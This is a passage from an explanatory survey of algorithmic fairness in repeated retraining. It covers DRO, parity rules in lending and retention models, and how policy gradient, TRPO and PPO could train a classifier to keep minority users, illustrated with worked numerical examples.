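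Peet-Pare and colleagues also adapted the theory of performative prediction to repeated DRO. They proved that retraining converges to a stable classifier, one that DRO would choose again on the data that results from deploying it. The proof requires that the worst-case distribution shift only slightly when the classifier changes, and that the worst-case loss be smooth and strongly convex. They did not establish when these conditions hold. In tests on credit data, where loan applicants adjusted some of their features, DRO converged about as reliably as ERM, and neither converged when applicants reacted very strongly.

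A classifier can converge to a stable solution and still serve one group badly. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that stable solutions can involve severe polarisation and large differences in loss between groups. It also finds that common fairness mechanisms may fail under these conditions and can prevent retraining from converging. Peet-Pare and colleagues expect DRO to converge to fair outcomes, but their evidence is the simulation above, not the theorem.

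Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, extend the convergence results to a ball defined by how far examples would have to move. This ball can include people unlike anyone in the data, and convergence holds under similar conditions. They also bound the distance between the stable classifier and the best one, and attribute this distance to retraining myopically on current observations. In their credit simulation, DRO was more accurate than ERM after deployment when applicants reacted, and less accurate when they did not. They measured overall accuracy, so the simulation does not show who benefited.

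*Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) uses DRO to guard against errors in a model of how people react. Because it needs such a model, it is closer to planning than to the static methods here.

### Learning only from those who stayed

Hashimoto and colleagues assume that each round's data from a group are a random sample of that group, so a smaller group supplies fewer examples from the same distribution. That assumption is plausible if errors are random across members, but much less plausible if the same people are misclassified every time, as speakers with the strongest accents may be.

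Suppose a classifier serves 100 minority users and misclassifies 40 of them, all of whom leave. In the next round, the group's measured error rate is 0% because only the 60 correctly classified users remain, but the same classifier would still misclassify 40% of the original group. If the majority has an error rate of 5%, minimax training now prioritises the majority, and DRO has no high minority losses to emphasise. Reweighting the new data cannot correct this because the data include no examples from the users who left.

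Chen and colleagues simulate users who leave in roughly this way and compute the minimax and DRO objectives from active users only. On their synthetic data, both methods left the minority with a lower participation density than ERM did.

Newcomers reveal only part of the problem. If ten people like the original 100 join the 60 who stayed, the classifier will misclassify about four of the ten, which brings the measured error rate only to 4 out of 70, or 5.7%, still far below 40%. A company could estimate the rate more accurately by measuring errors only on each newcomer's first use, before anyone has had a reason to leave. With ten newcomers per round, this estimate would be noisy, and it would be too low if people with the strongest accents had heard about the recogniser's errors from friends and never tried it.

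## Does imposing equal treatment at every retraining step solve the problem?

DRO and minimax training change how much each user or group counts. A company can instead go on minimising average loss and add a rule that some rate must be the same in every group. Four such rules matter here:

- Statistical parity: the same share of each group gets the positive prediction, such as an approved loan.
- Equal opportunity: the same share of each group's qualified members gets it.
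- Equalised odds: equal opportunity holds, and the same share of each group's unqualified members also gets it.
- Equalised loss: every group has the same group risk.

### How a parity rule can start the spiral

An app could tell people whether they have a certain illness, which affects 70% of group A and 30% of group B. With a separate cut-off for each group, it could be right about everyone, whatever the group sizes. Statistical parity prevents this by requiring the app to give a positive result to the same share q of both groups. For any q between 30% and 70%, the lowest possible error rates are 70% − q for A and q − 30% for B. Lowering one raises the other by the same amount, so the average error across all users is lowest when q equals the larger group's illness rate. If A makes up 51% of users, this means no errors for A and a 40% error rate for B.

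If 90% of users stay after a correct result and none stay after an error, A's retention rate is 0.9 and B's is 0.54. With equal arrivals of β in each group, A settles at 10β users and B at about 2.2β. Without the parity rule, both would settle at 10β. Few people would demand equal diagnosis rates, but rules with less obvious flaws can have the same effect.

Zhang and colleagues prove this for classifiers that accept everyone whose score is above a threshold, with one threshold per group. Without a fairness rule, the company would set each threshold at that group's best value, and group sizes would not matter. A parity rule ties the thresholds together, so raising one means raising the other. If the two best values break the rule, the company has to compromise between them, weighting each group's loss by the group's share of the population. As a group's share grows, its threshold therefore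 moves closer to its best value, and the other group's threshold moves further from its own.

Their central assumption, the monotonicity condition, compares two mixes of users. The classifier trained on the mix with more of group A must give A a higher retention rate, and B a lower one, than the classifier trained on the other mix. This holds whenever departures rise with the same group loss that the company minimises, and that loss changes whenever the mix does. It also holds under statistical parity, equal opportunity or a single shared threshold in their model, if the score distributions stay fixed. (Their version of equal opportunity equalises the share of unqualified people accepted, but they note that the analysis is essentially the same.)

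Theorem 1 describes what follows. The groups must start in the same proportion as their arrivals and both must be growing, as they would be in a service that starts nearly empty. If A then has the higher retention rate in the first round, its share rises in every later round. A's retention rate keeps rising and B's keeps falling, so a share that has started to move never turns back. The sizes converge to the ratio

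size of A / size of B = (β_A/β_B) · (1 − π_B)/(1 − π_A)

where the β's are the arrivals per round and the π's are the final retention rates. Zhang and colleagues warn that a group may disappear entirely, but constant arrivals prevent this. The drift can speed up if the classifier also slowly changes the people in each group, for instance because those it misjudges leave first.

### Equalising what makes people stay

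A rule prevents the drift if it equalises whatever makes people stay. When departures depend only on group risk, equalised loss gives both groups the same retention rate, so the ratio of their sizes eventually matches the ratio of their arrivals. Equalised loss had this effect in Zhang and colleagues' simulations with bell-shaped score distributions. Under the other three rules, one group came to dominate, even in some cases where the other group had more arrivals. In some settings, a small change in arrivals led to a very different final population. The simulations assume the link between errors and departures, so they illustrate the theorem but provide little evidence about real users.

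People may also leave for reasons other than errors. Loan applicants, for instance, may care more about approval than about accuracy. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest working backwards from a model of how users react:

1. Write each group's next size as a function of its present size and its threshold.
2. Find the pairs of thresholds at which both group sizes settle.
3. Keep the pairs whose final sizes come closest to the proportions of arrivals, and allow the company to use only those.

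For example, the classifier might affect both the retention rate π and the fraction a of potential newcomers who join. A group's size then settles at β·a/(1−π), so the rule has to equalise a/(1−π) across groups, not π alone. A group with 90% retention that attracts half its potential newcomers ends up the same size, 5β, as one with 80% retention that attracts all of them. The method guarantees balance only in the long run, and in a simulation the groups were out of balance at first. It also requires the company to know how users react, though the company uses this knowledge only once, to choose the constraint.

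Equalising loss can keep groups in proportion without keeping them large. Two groups with error rates of 50% satisfy equalised loss just as well as two groups with error rates of 5%. If users leave at a rate equal to their group's error rate, each group in the first pair settles at a size of 2β and each group in the second at 20β. Minimax training is safer in this respect. It can choose any classifier that gives the groups equal risks, so its highest group risk is never higher than under equalised loss.

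### When more loans lower a group's scores

Parity rules can fail in another way when decisions change people's prospects, because a positive decision can do harm. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied this in a single round of lending. In their model, an applicant's credit score determines the probability of repayment, and loans change the score as in the model that Creager and colleagues restate.

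The bank lends to the highest scores first. As it lends to more of a group, the group's average change in score rises to a peak, then falls and eventually turns negative. Liu and colleagues call this the outcome curve. They assume that a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to earn the bank a profit than to raise the borrower's expected score, since a default costs the bank the amount it lent while a repayment earns it only interest. A bank that maximises profit therefore stops at or before the peak and never lowers the group's average score. A parity rule can push lending towards the peak, which helps the group, or far enough past it to lower the group's average score.

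A small example shows both outcomes. A repaid loan adds 75 points and a default subtracts 150, so lending raises an applicant's expected score if the repayment probability is above 67%. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it needs a probability above 83%. In the larger group, 70% of applicants repay with probability 90% and the rest with probability 40%. In the smaller group, 20% repay with probability 90%, 20% with probability 75% and 60% with probability 40%. If the bank maximises profit under each rule, the smaller group fares as follows:

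| Rule | Smaller group's share of applicants | Share of smaller group given loans | Its average score change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% or 10% | 20% | +10.5 |
| Statistical parity | 5% or 10% | 70% | −3.75 |
| Equal opportunity | 10% | 40% | +14.25 |
| Equal opportunity | 5% | 77% | −8.1 |

Under statistical parity, the bank could avoid bad loans to the smaller group by lending less to everyone, but it would then lose profitable loans to the larger group, which contribute more to its total profit. Equal opportunity involves the same trade-off, but the bank's better choice changes depending on whether the smaller group makes up 10% or 5% of applicants. The group gets its best result in the table at one of these sizes and its worst at the other.

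Liu and colleagues prove in general that if lending to the smaller group at the larger group's profit-maximising rate would lower the smaller group's average score, statistical parity lowers that score whenever the group is small enough. A similar result holds for equal opportunity, and neither rule is better in every case. Equal opportunity can lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without any fairness rule.

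Parity rules look better if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, because it then starts out lending too little and can increase lending further before it does harm. Liu and colleagues also propose maximising the group's average score directly, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, this would mean lending to 40% of the smaller group, whatever its share of applicants, and would cost the bank 0.1 units per applicant in that group. The bank would need a reasonable model of how loans change scores, but only one round ahead.

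### The same rules over many rounds

In Liu and colleagues' model, a refusal does no harm and lending happens only once. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (Williams and Kolter, 2019) changes both assumptions and reaches a much more favourable conclusion about parity rules. In its model, refusals move a group's average repayment probability towards a low baseline, while loans move it towards the average among borrowers, minus a small penalty. If the lender never changes its threshold, the group's average converges to the same value regardless of where it started. A myopic lender uses the same fixed threshold for everyone, so both groups end up with the same average.

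A lender that plans ahead for profit can widen the gap between groups. In one example, the lender earns 25% interest and uses a discount factor of 0.6. A group that starts with an average repayment probability of at least 0.76 ends at 0.976, while a group that starts lower ends at 0.617. The lender accepts early losses on a group if the group's improvement will make up for them soon enough. Otherwise it neglects that group and may set a stricter threshold for it than for the better-off group.

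Williams and Kolter prove that a parity rule (statistical parity, equal opportunity or a shared threshold) prevents this split, provided the interest rate is not too high. Under these rules the poorer group never faces the stricter threshold, and in the relevant range a lower threshold leads to a higher long-run average, so the poorer group catches up. But if the lender judges one group's applicants less accurately than the other's, the groups converge only in special cases. This could easily happen when a lender has less data on a small group.

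Convergence also doesn't guarantee that anyone benefits. In a simulation with US credit scores, equal opportunity improved both groups, but a shared threshold left both worse off than under any other policy tested.

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, calculated how much profit a lender loses under a fairness rule that requires the groups' average scores to end up within a chosen distance of each other. In a single round, a lender that meets a strict version of this rule can lose almost all of its profit, even when the groups start with nearly identical scores.

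An "investment policy" can make this cost small over many rounds. The lender accepts anyone whose score is not expected to fall, even if it expects to lose money on the loan. Because scores have a maximum, borrowers from both groups gather near the top, where lending is most profitable, and the early losses become a negligible part of the total. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this policy reduced the gap and earned more in total than a policy that maximised immediate profit and two policies that limited the gap in every round.

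The proofs rely on strong assumptions. In one version, defaults must be very rare among people who receive loans, and people with the maximum score must never default. The permitted gap must also be wide enough to allow for people whose scores are too low for any loan. Still, the investment policy uses only an estimate of the next score change, with no search over future rounds and no parity rule. Its advantage over the per-round rules in the simulation therefore comes from a better objective rather than from planning over more rounds.

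### Where static rules do well

Enforcing a parity rule, equalised odds, also prevented disparity amplification in the two-Gaussian simulation where ERM lost accuracy on one group and DRO preserved it. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, repeated the simulation with a step added after ERM training. To satisfy equalised odds, this step randomly changes some predictions, with probabilities that depend on the original prediction and the user's group. DRO was slightly more accurate.

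This fits Zhang and colleagues' lesson. If a share p of a group has positive labels, its error rate is

p × (share of positives missed) + (1 − p) × (share of negatives wrongly accepted)

Under equalised odds, the classifier misses the same share of positives and wrongly accepts the same share of negatives in every group. If the groups also have the same proportion of positives, p, their error rates are equal and, in this simulation, so are their retention rates. If p differs, a gap remains. For example, when the classifier misses 20% of positives and wrongly accepts 5% of negatives, the error rate is 15.5% for a group with p = 70% and 9.5% for a group with p = 30%.

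The method still worked when 45% of the group labels used to set the probabilities were wrong in each group, and when 10% were wrong in one group and 80% in the other. Awasthi and colleagues prove that using noisy group labels does not make the classifier treat the groups less equally than before if two conditions hold. The two groups' rates of wrong labels must add up to at most 100%, and the labeling errors must be unrelated to the classifier's predictions once the true label and group are known.

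Unlike DRO, the method needs each user's correct group when it makes a prediction. It also works only from the original prediction, so it cannot train a speech recogniser to understand a neglected accent. Much of the equality probably comes from extra errors for the better-served group. This equality can still help in a feedback loop because it keeps the groups balanced in the next training set.

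*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* reports that a fairer static policy can be better for both the decision-maker and the people it judges. In the paper's lending model, the lender uses current data to choose a policy, placing a weight between 0 and 1 on fairness relative to its own loss. In the main case, fairness means a low rejection rate for the group that the lender rejects most. The paper then applies each policy once, updates everyone's scores and compares the policies on the resulting populations.

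The condition concerns disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point, where a loan makes neither a profit nor a loss on average. Accepting them must leave them, on average, in a state that costs the lender less than the state they would be in if refused. If so, any fairness weight below some positive level can be raised to one that is at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group, and strictly better for one of them.

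With the payoffs in the earlier example, the lender breaks even on an applicant whose repayment probability is 5/6. If a repaid loan raises that probability to 90%, the next loan is worth 0.4 units to the lender. If the borrower defaults, the lender can refuse the next application. Accepting this applicant is therefore worth 5/6 × 0.4, or about 0.33 units, in the next round, while refusing is worth nothing.

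The paper tests this on US FICO credit scores, with a simulated pool of 500,000 applicants, 88% of them white and 12% Black. A default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points and a refusal lowered it by 50. When repayment added 37.5 points, every fairness weight below about 0.09 was a poor choice in this sense. That limit rose to about 0.19 when repayment added 75 points and about 0.27 when it added 150. At these three limits, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 620, 580 and 550 respectively, while the cut-off for white applicants stayed the same.

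When fairness instead meant equal rejection rates, the lender also became stricter with white applicants, and in the tested setting its loss was lowest when it ignored fairness. The general condition is harder to meet under this definition. The lender's gain on the disadvantaged group must outweigh its loss on the other group, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the other.

These comparisons cover one update of the scores and leave out the lender's losses on the first round of loans, which may be substantial at a cut-off well below break-even. If the lender measures loss by counting errors, including refusals of people who would have repaid, it can also benefit from defaults, because borrowers who default become less likely to repay and refusing them next time is more often correct. In a simulation where repayment never raised scores, small increases in the fairness weight improved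 the lender's accuracy while making Black applicants less likely to repay.

### Changing the loss so that retraining settles

A penalty on the variance of group losses, a common fairness mechanism, can stop retraining from converging. Jin and colleagues show that the penalty can make the training objective non-convex, which removes the guarantee of convergence.

They also present an example in which DRO never settles. The two groups of users are at −1 and +1, each model attracts more of the group it serves better, and θ swings between 0.2 and −0.2 forever. But the example sets each round's weights from the previous model's losses. Exact DRO chooses θ against the worst weights for that same θ, which gives θ = 0 in every round and would have kept the groups equal. The example is therefore evidence against using the previous model's losses as a shortcut, not against DRO itself.

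Their remedy is to minimise

average loss + ρ × (average of the squared group losses)

where the average of the squares weights each group by its share, and ρ sets the strength of the fairness term. Squaring makes high losses count for more and keeps the objective convex. A version without group labels squares each user's loss instead. A third version multiplies each group's weight by 1 + ρ × its previous loss. Retraining converges to a single stable point if the population reacts weakly enough to each new model, and a larger ρ makes this requirement stricter. For two groups whose shares depend on their losses, Jin and colleagues prove that increasing ρ in the group-level version never widens the loss gap at the stable point. The proof assumes that the larger group always has the lower loss.

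All three versions reduced unfairness in simulations with synthetic data, credit records and handwritten digits. Some runs remained unstable on the digits, where the model was a small neural network that didn't meet the theory's assumptions.

The new stable point can still favour the majority, because group shares remain in the formula. With 90% of users at +1 and 10% at −1, ERM sets θ to 0.8, which gives the majority a loss of 0.04 and the minority a loss of 3.24. No matter how large ρ is, the group-level version never brings θ below about 0.35, where the losses are 0.42 and 1.82. Minimax training would set θ to 0 and give both groups a loss of 1.

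### When a static rule is enough

In the basic retention model, a higher retention rate in one round never makes a group smaller later. If all groups have the same arrivals and react to errors in the same way, the group with the highest risk ends up smallest. Minimax training minimizes the highest group risk, so no other fixed classifier leaves the smallest group larger. The company can therefore repeat the same static rule each round.

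This requires the company to measure each group's risk on everyone the classifier might serve, including people who have left. At least one permitted classifier must also serve every group well enough to keep that group's members. If users care about something other than errors, the company has to target that instead.

The argument fails when the current choice affects more than the size of each group. For example, the choice may bring in recordings that make a better recogniser possible, or change borrowers' chances of repaying. Even then, a one-round rule can work if its objective includes the value of that change, as the investment policy's objective does.

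## How do policy gradient, TRPO and PPO train a classifier to plan for who stays?

An invented example shows how a planner can disagree with both ERM and minimax training. Two groups with equally many potential users have participation densities of 0.6 and 0.4. Each round multiplies a group's density by 1.25 times the classifier's accuracy on that group, so the group grows if the accuracy is above 80% and shrinks if it is below. The company has three classifiers to choose from. If it keeps one of them for two rounds, the densities end up as follows:

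| Classifier | Accuracy on the two groups | Final densities | Lower density | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% and 70% | 0.846 and 0.306 | 0.306 | 1.152 |
| B | 82% and 82% | 0.630 and 0.420 | 0.420 | 1.051 |
| C | 75% and 95% | 0.527 and 0.564 | 0.527 | 1.091 |

ERM picks A, which classifies 85% of current users correctly, compared with 82% for B and 83% for C. Minimax training picks B, whose highest group error rate is 18%, compared with 30% for A and 25% for C. A planner that protects whichever group ends up smaller picks C. Under C, the initially smaller group, which started at a density of 0.4, ends up larger, but the smaller group's final density is still well above the smaller group's final density under A or B.

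As with the two recognisers, the objective matters more here than the horizon, because C already gives the highest minimum after one round (0.475, against 0.41 for B and 0.35 for A).

When the company can switch classifiers, planning several rounds ahead gives a better result than planning only for the next one. Over five rounds, keeping B leaves the smaller group at a density of 0.453, and keeping C leaves it at 0.435. A rule that always maximises the minimum density in the next round uses C twice and then B, and reaches 0.568. The best five-round plan uses C three times, then A, then B, and reaches 0.601. Its third round of C temporarily lowers the minimum density to 0.494, whereas B would have raised it to 0.541.

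With three classifiers and five rounds, there are only 243 plans, so a computer can try them all. A real classifier may have millions of parameters, and the company does not know how its users will react. Policy gradient (PG), TRPO and PPO search for good behaviour under these conditions by trial and error.

### User retention as a Markov decision process

Chen and colleagues model user retention as an MDP that tracks every potential user:

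- The state is a list with a 1 for each active user and a 0 for everyone else.
- The action is the list of labels that the classifier predicts. Only the predictions for active users affect what happens next.
- The reward is calculated from the participation densities.
- The transition rule keeps every active user whom the classifier gets right. A misclassified user stays only with a small probability ε, and an inactive user joins with a small probability α.

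With 1,000 potential users in each of two groups, there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible states, too many to list an action for each in a table. The policy is therefore the classifier itself. Because the classifier's parameters are shared across all users, the planner cannot change one person's prediction in isolation.

Under these rules, if the classifier never changes, a group's density settles slightly above the classifier's accuracy on that group. Everyone it classifies correctly eventually joins and never leaves. People it misclassifies come and go, and on average a share α/(1 − ε + α) of them is active. If α is 0.05 and ε is 0.1 (invented values), the share is about 5%, so a group with 80% accuracy settles at a density of 0.81. A high reward therefore requires accuracy on people who are currently absent and supply no data.

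Chen and colleagues suggest the sum of the densities as a reward, which would favour A in the example above. The sum of their logarithms, which penalises low densities heavily, would favour C.

An MDP also requires the next state to depend only on the present state and action. A list of active users meets this condition if people react only to the latest prediction. If people leave after a third error, the state must also include each person's error count. One of Chen and colleagues' two simulators contains such users.

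### From total reward to a gradient

Policy gradient needs a policy with some randomness. For each active user, the classifier gives every label a probability and then draws one label, so a label with probability 0.7 is drawn 70% of the time. The policy π(a|s) is the probability of the whole list of predictions a when the state is s.

A trajectory is one complete history of states, actions and rewards. Its probability p is the probability of the starting state, multiplied in each round by the probability of the action and by the probability of the next state. The goal is to maximise the expected total reward:

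J = sum over all trajectories of p × (total reward)

There are far too many trajectories to add up, so the method has to estimate the gradient of J from a sample. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the steps:

1. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. This turns the gradient of J into an average, over trajectories drawn with the current policy, of the total reward times the gradient of log p.
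2. The logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum. The terms for the starting state and for users' reactions do not contain the classifier's parameters, so their gradients are zero. Only the terms log π(a|s) remain.
3. An action in round t cannot affect earlier rewards. The method can therefore replace the total reward with G_t, the sum of the rewards from round t onwards.

The result is

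gradient of J = average of [ sum over rounds of G_t × gradient of log π(a_t|s_t) ]

The method takes a small step in this direction, collects new trajectories with the changed classifier and repeats.

Ordinary training with the logistic loss has a similar form, but it raises the log probability of the correct label for each user. Policy gradient raises the log probability of the label that the classifier happened to produce, in proportion to the reward that followed. The correct label does not appear in this formula and influences training only through who stays.

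Step 2 removes users' reactions from the calculation, so the company does not need to know the transition rule. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that dynamic programming, an older way to solve MDPs, does need this rule. How people react still affects policy gradient, but only through the rewards in the sampled trajectories.

### Why the estimate is noisy

Suppose a policy chooses between classifiers A and C from the example with equal probability, keeps its choice for two rounds and receives the lower final density as its reward. The probability of choosing C is the logistic function of a single parameter x. The gradient of the log probability of the choice with respect to x is then +0.5 after choosing C and −0.5 after choosing A.

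A trial of C gives an estimate of 0.5 × 0.527 = 0.264, and a trial of A gives −0.5 × 0.306 = −0.153. The average of the two, 0.055, is correct, and its positive sign means that C should become more likely. But an update from a trial of A alone would make C less likely, because A also earned a positive reward.

Subtracting the average reward, 0.417, fixes this. C now scores +0.111 and A scores −0.111, and both trials give an estimate of 0.055. The subtracted number, called a baseline, leaves the average estimate unchanged as long as it does not depend on the action, because the action probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives this proof.

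The usual baseline is V(s), the expected future reward from state s under the current policy. If Q(s,a) is the expected future reward after taking action a in that state, the difference

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

is the advantage of the action. It is positive for actions that do better than the policy's average in that state. According to Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, weighting each action by its advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance.

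A baseline that ignores the state may not reduce noise enough. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) studied language models that search for information over several turns. As the number of turns grew, a fixed baseline could drift further from the true expected reward, and in extreme cases it can leave more noise than no baseline. User retention could have the same problem because the expected future reward changes whenever the densities do.

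Even with a perfect baseline, whether each user stays is still partly random. In a group of 1,000, one person's departure changes the density by 0.001. If all 1,000 are active and each stays with probability 0.9, the density has a standard deviation of about 0.009 from chance alone. The effect of a single prediction is therefore much smaller than the noise from everyone else, and reducing that noise to a tenth takes 100 times as many trajectories.

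The noise also grows with the horizon, because the rewards that follow an action depend on many later actions. In a run of 50 rounds, the return used to judge the first round's predictions also depends on the next 49 classifiers. A discount factor γ below 1 reduces this noise by giving little weight to rewards more than about 1/(1 − γ) rounds ahead, but it can also mean that slow damage barely affects training. In Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation, ERM's accuracy on one group fell sharply only after about 300 rounds. A reward 300 rounds ahead has a weight of about 5% if γ is 0.99 and practically none if γ is 0.9.

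In practice, V is unknown, so a second model called a critic estimates it. The simplest estimate of the advantage is

r + γ·V(next state) − V(present state)

where r is the reward just received. The critic's forecast replaces the rest of the trajectory, which removes much of the noise but introduces a bias if the forecast is wrong. Schulman and colleagues blend estimates that look different numbers of rounds ahead, with a parameter λ that runs from 0 (one round of observed rewards) to 1 (all of them). They consider bias the more serious problem, because more data reduce noise but do not remove bias. A critic that has rarely met a population with few minority users could misjudge what such a population is worth.

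### TRPO limits how far the classifier moves

Plain policy gradient needs fresh trajectories after every update. Larger updates would require fewer trajectories overall, but the gradient is reliable only for small changes to the current parameters. One update that is too large could drive away users whom the old classifier had kept, and the next batch of data would come only from the users who remained.

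Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, addressed this with a "surrogate" objective that estimates how good a new policy is from the old policy's trajectories:

surrogate = average over the old trajectories of [ ratio × advantage ]

The ratio is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. If the old classifier gave a prediction a probability of 0.4 and the new one gives it 0.6, the ratio is 1.5, so that prediction is weighted 1.5 times as much.

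The ratio corrects for the changed predictions but not for the changed population, because the states in the data still come from running the old classifier. The surrogate includes each changed prediction's effect on who stays, as if the old classifier made the predictions in every later round. It leaves out the combined effect of changing the predictions in all rounds at once. This error is small only while the old and new classifiers are similar.

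TRPO therefore maximises the surrogate under a limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(old probability / new probability) over actions drawn from the old policy. Each update has three steps:

1. Run the old policy and record the states, the actions and the rewards that followed.
2. Use these records to estimate the surrogate and the average divergence for any new parameters.
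3. Choose parameters that raise the surrogate while keeping the average divergence below a limit δ.

Schulman and colleagues set the limit δ to 0.01 in all their experiments. For a single yes/no prediction, moving a probability from 0.4 to 0.47 gives a divergence just under this limit. Moving it from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a divergence of 0.081, about eight times the limit.

How strict this limit is for a classifier depends on what counts as one action. If the action is the whole list of predictions, the divergences of individual users add up. A limit of 0.01 spread evenly over 1,000 users lets each probability move only from 0.4 to about 0.402. If the company treats each user as a separate sample and averages the divergence over users, a small group's predictions can change a lot. Probabilities for a group with 5% of users could go from 0.4 to about 0.7 if everyone else's predictions stayed the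 same.

The limit comes from a theorem. A policy's true performance is at least its surrogate score minus C times the largest divergence in any state, where

C = 4·m·γ/(1 − γ)²

and m is the largest absolute advantage. Maximising this lower bound at each update would guarantee that performance never falls. But C is 360m when γ is 0.9 and 39,600m when γ is 0.99, so a planner that looks further ahead has a much weaker guarantee for a step of the same size. With a penalty this large the steps would be tiny. TRPO therefore uses a fixed limit and the average divergence instead of the largest one, which gives up the strict guarantee. Schulman and colleagues report that performance still tended to improve steadily on simulated robots and Atari video games.

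*Trust Region Policy Optimization* says that TRPO's third step, which approximately solves a constrained problem, takes only slightly more computation than calculating a gradient. But *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) calls TRPO highly inefficient because it has to solve that problem at every update.

### PPO removes the reward for moving too far

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the constraint with a change to the objective. PPO clips the ratio to a range around 1, usually 0.8 to 1.2, and then takes the lower of two products:

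min( ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage )

There are four cases in which the ratio has left this range:

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped product | Clipped product | PPO counts | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the probability |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the probability |

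In the first row, a good prediction has already become 50% more probable. PPO treats the ratio as 1.2, so making the prediction even more probable doesn't increase the objective. In the second row, a bad prediction has become half as probable, and PPO stops lowering its probability. The last two rows show changes in the wrong direction, such as a good prediction that has become less probable. In these rows the minimum is the unclipped product, so the gradient can reverse the change.

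Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio further from 1 but does not prevent it. All predictions share the same parameters, so an update that helps other users can still push a clipped ratio further out. Small changes also compound when the action is a long list of predictions. If each of 1,000 predictions becomes 0.1% more probable, the ratio for the whole list is about 2.7, well outside the clipping range.

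PPO can reuse one batch of trajectories for several rounds of updates, which helps when data are hard to collect. Schulman and colleagues tested how much the clipping contributes on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with a clip range of 0.2, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, mainly because the score on one task fell far below the random policy's. The best version with a penalty on KL divergence averaged 0.74.

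PPO's lead was less clear on 49 Atari games. Averaged over all of training, PPO had the highest reward in 30 games and a rival method, ACER, in 18. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19. Robots and games don't resemble a population of users who may leave for good, so these results are weak evidence of which method would keep a minority group from leaving.

### How the retention study writes these methods

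Chen and colleagues' formulas for PG, TRPO and PPO differ from the originals. All three begin with "arg min", which selects the parameters that minimise what follows, although the goal is to maximise reward. Taken literally, they would select the classifier that drives away the most users. The PG formula also has the gradient in place of the objective, and the TRPO formula omits the limit on divergence that the accompanying text describes. These are probably notation errors, since TRPO raised participation in one of their simulations.

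The formulas also weight actions by the raw return G_t instead of the advantage. For PG, this gives the correct gradient on average but makes the estimate noisier. The same is true for TRPO, because replacing the advantage with Q changes the surrogate only by a constant.

PPO is more sensitive to this choice because its clipping depends on the sign of the weight. If the reward is a sum of densities, the return is never negative, so every prediction counts as good. Once the probability of a harmful prediction has fallen by half, that sample contributes no gradient in the original method, but with a positive raw return its gradient pulls the probability back up.

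Chen and colleagues' version also takes the minimum of the two ratios before multiplying by the return. This makes no difference while returns are positive, but it would if they were replaced with advantages, which can be negative. A bad prediction with a ratio of 1.5 would then count as −1.2 and have no gradient, so PPO would no longer correct it.

### What it takes to learn from users' reactions

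None of the three methods builds an explicit model of the population. The TRPO paper states that its method does not try to estimate the system's dynamics. A critic predicts future reward, but not who will leave or what would bring them back. The learner gets all other information about retention from sampled trajectories.

A simulator can generate many trajectories quickly, but a company that released a new classifier every month would need more than four years to collect a single trajectory of 50 rounds, and it has only one population to test on. TRPO has a variant called "vine" that reduces noise by returning to the same state several times and trying different actions from it. This requires a simulator, because nobody can restore a group of users who have left. Shen and colleagues describe GRPO, a more recent method for training language models that compares several attempts at the same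 task instead of using a critic. For user retention, it would need several futures for the same starting population.

Exploration also drives users away. A policy that always chooses the action that currently looks best may miss a better one, so these methods keep some randomness in their actions. This randomness makes a classifier mislabel some users it could have classified correctly. Suppose it gives every user's correct label a probability of 0.9. It would make no mistakes if it always output the most probable label, but sampling labels from these probabilities misclassifies about 10% of users in each round, and under Chen and colleagues' rules most of those users leave. PPO often includes a bonus for randomness, which makes this problem worse during training.

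Chen, Li and Zhang (2023) note in *Fairness In a Non-Stationary Environment From an Optimal Control Perspective* that a learner with a model of its environment can simulate experience and so needs fewer real interactions. But the model may be wrong, whereas PG, TRPO and PPO learn from what users actually do.

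## What happened when both kinds of method were run on the same simulated users?

Chen and colleagues ran three reinforcement learning methods (PG, TRPO and PPO) and three static methods (ERM, minimax training and DRO) on the same simulated users. They also tested optimal control, which plans with a simplified model of how each group's density responds to the classifier. On artificial data, optimal control beat the static methods by a wide margin under one of two rules for when users leave. On two real datasets, the reinforcement learning methods did about as well as ERM or slightly worse.

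### The goal

Chen and colleagues call their goal asymptotically fair participation. A sequence of classifiers achieves it if every group's participation density tends to 1 as the rounds continue. They expect an accurate classifier to attract users whose data make the next classifier more accurate. They also note that a group that is nearly absent at the start is much harder to bring back.

A simulation has to stop somewhere, so each method is judged by the densities in the last round. The score is the average of −ln(density) over the groups. The paper's formula is a sum, but the reported numbers are averages. A score of 0 means that everyone is active. Halving either group's density adds about 0.35, whether it falls from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.4 to 0.2, so a large majority cannot easily make up for a vanishing minority.

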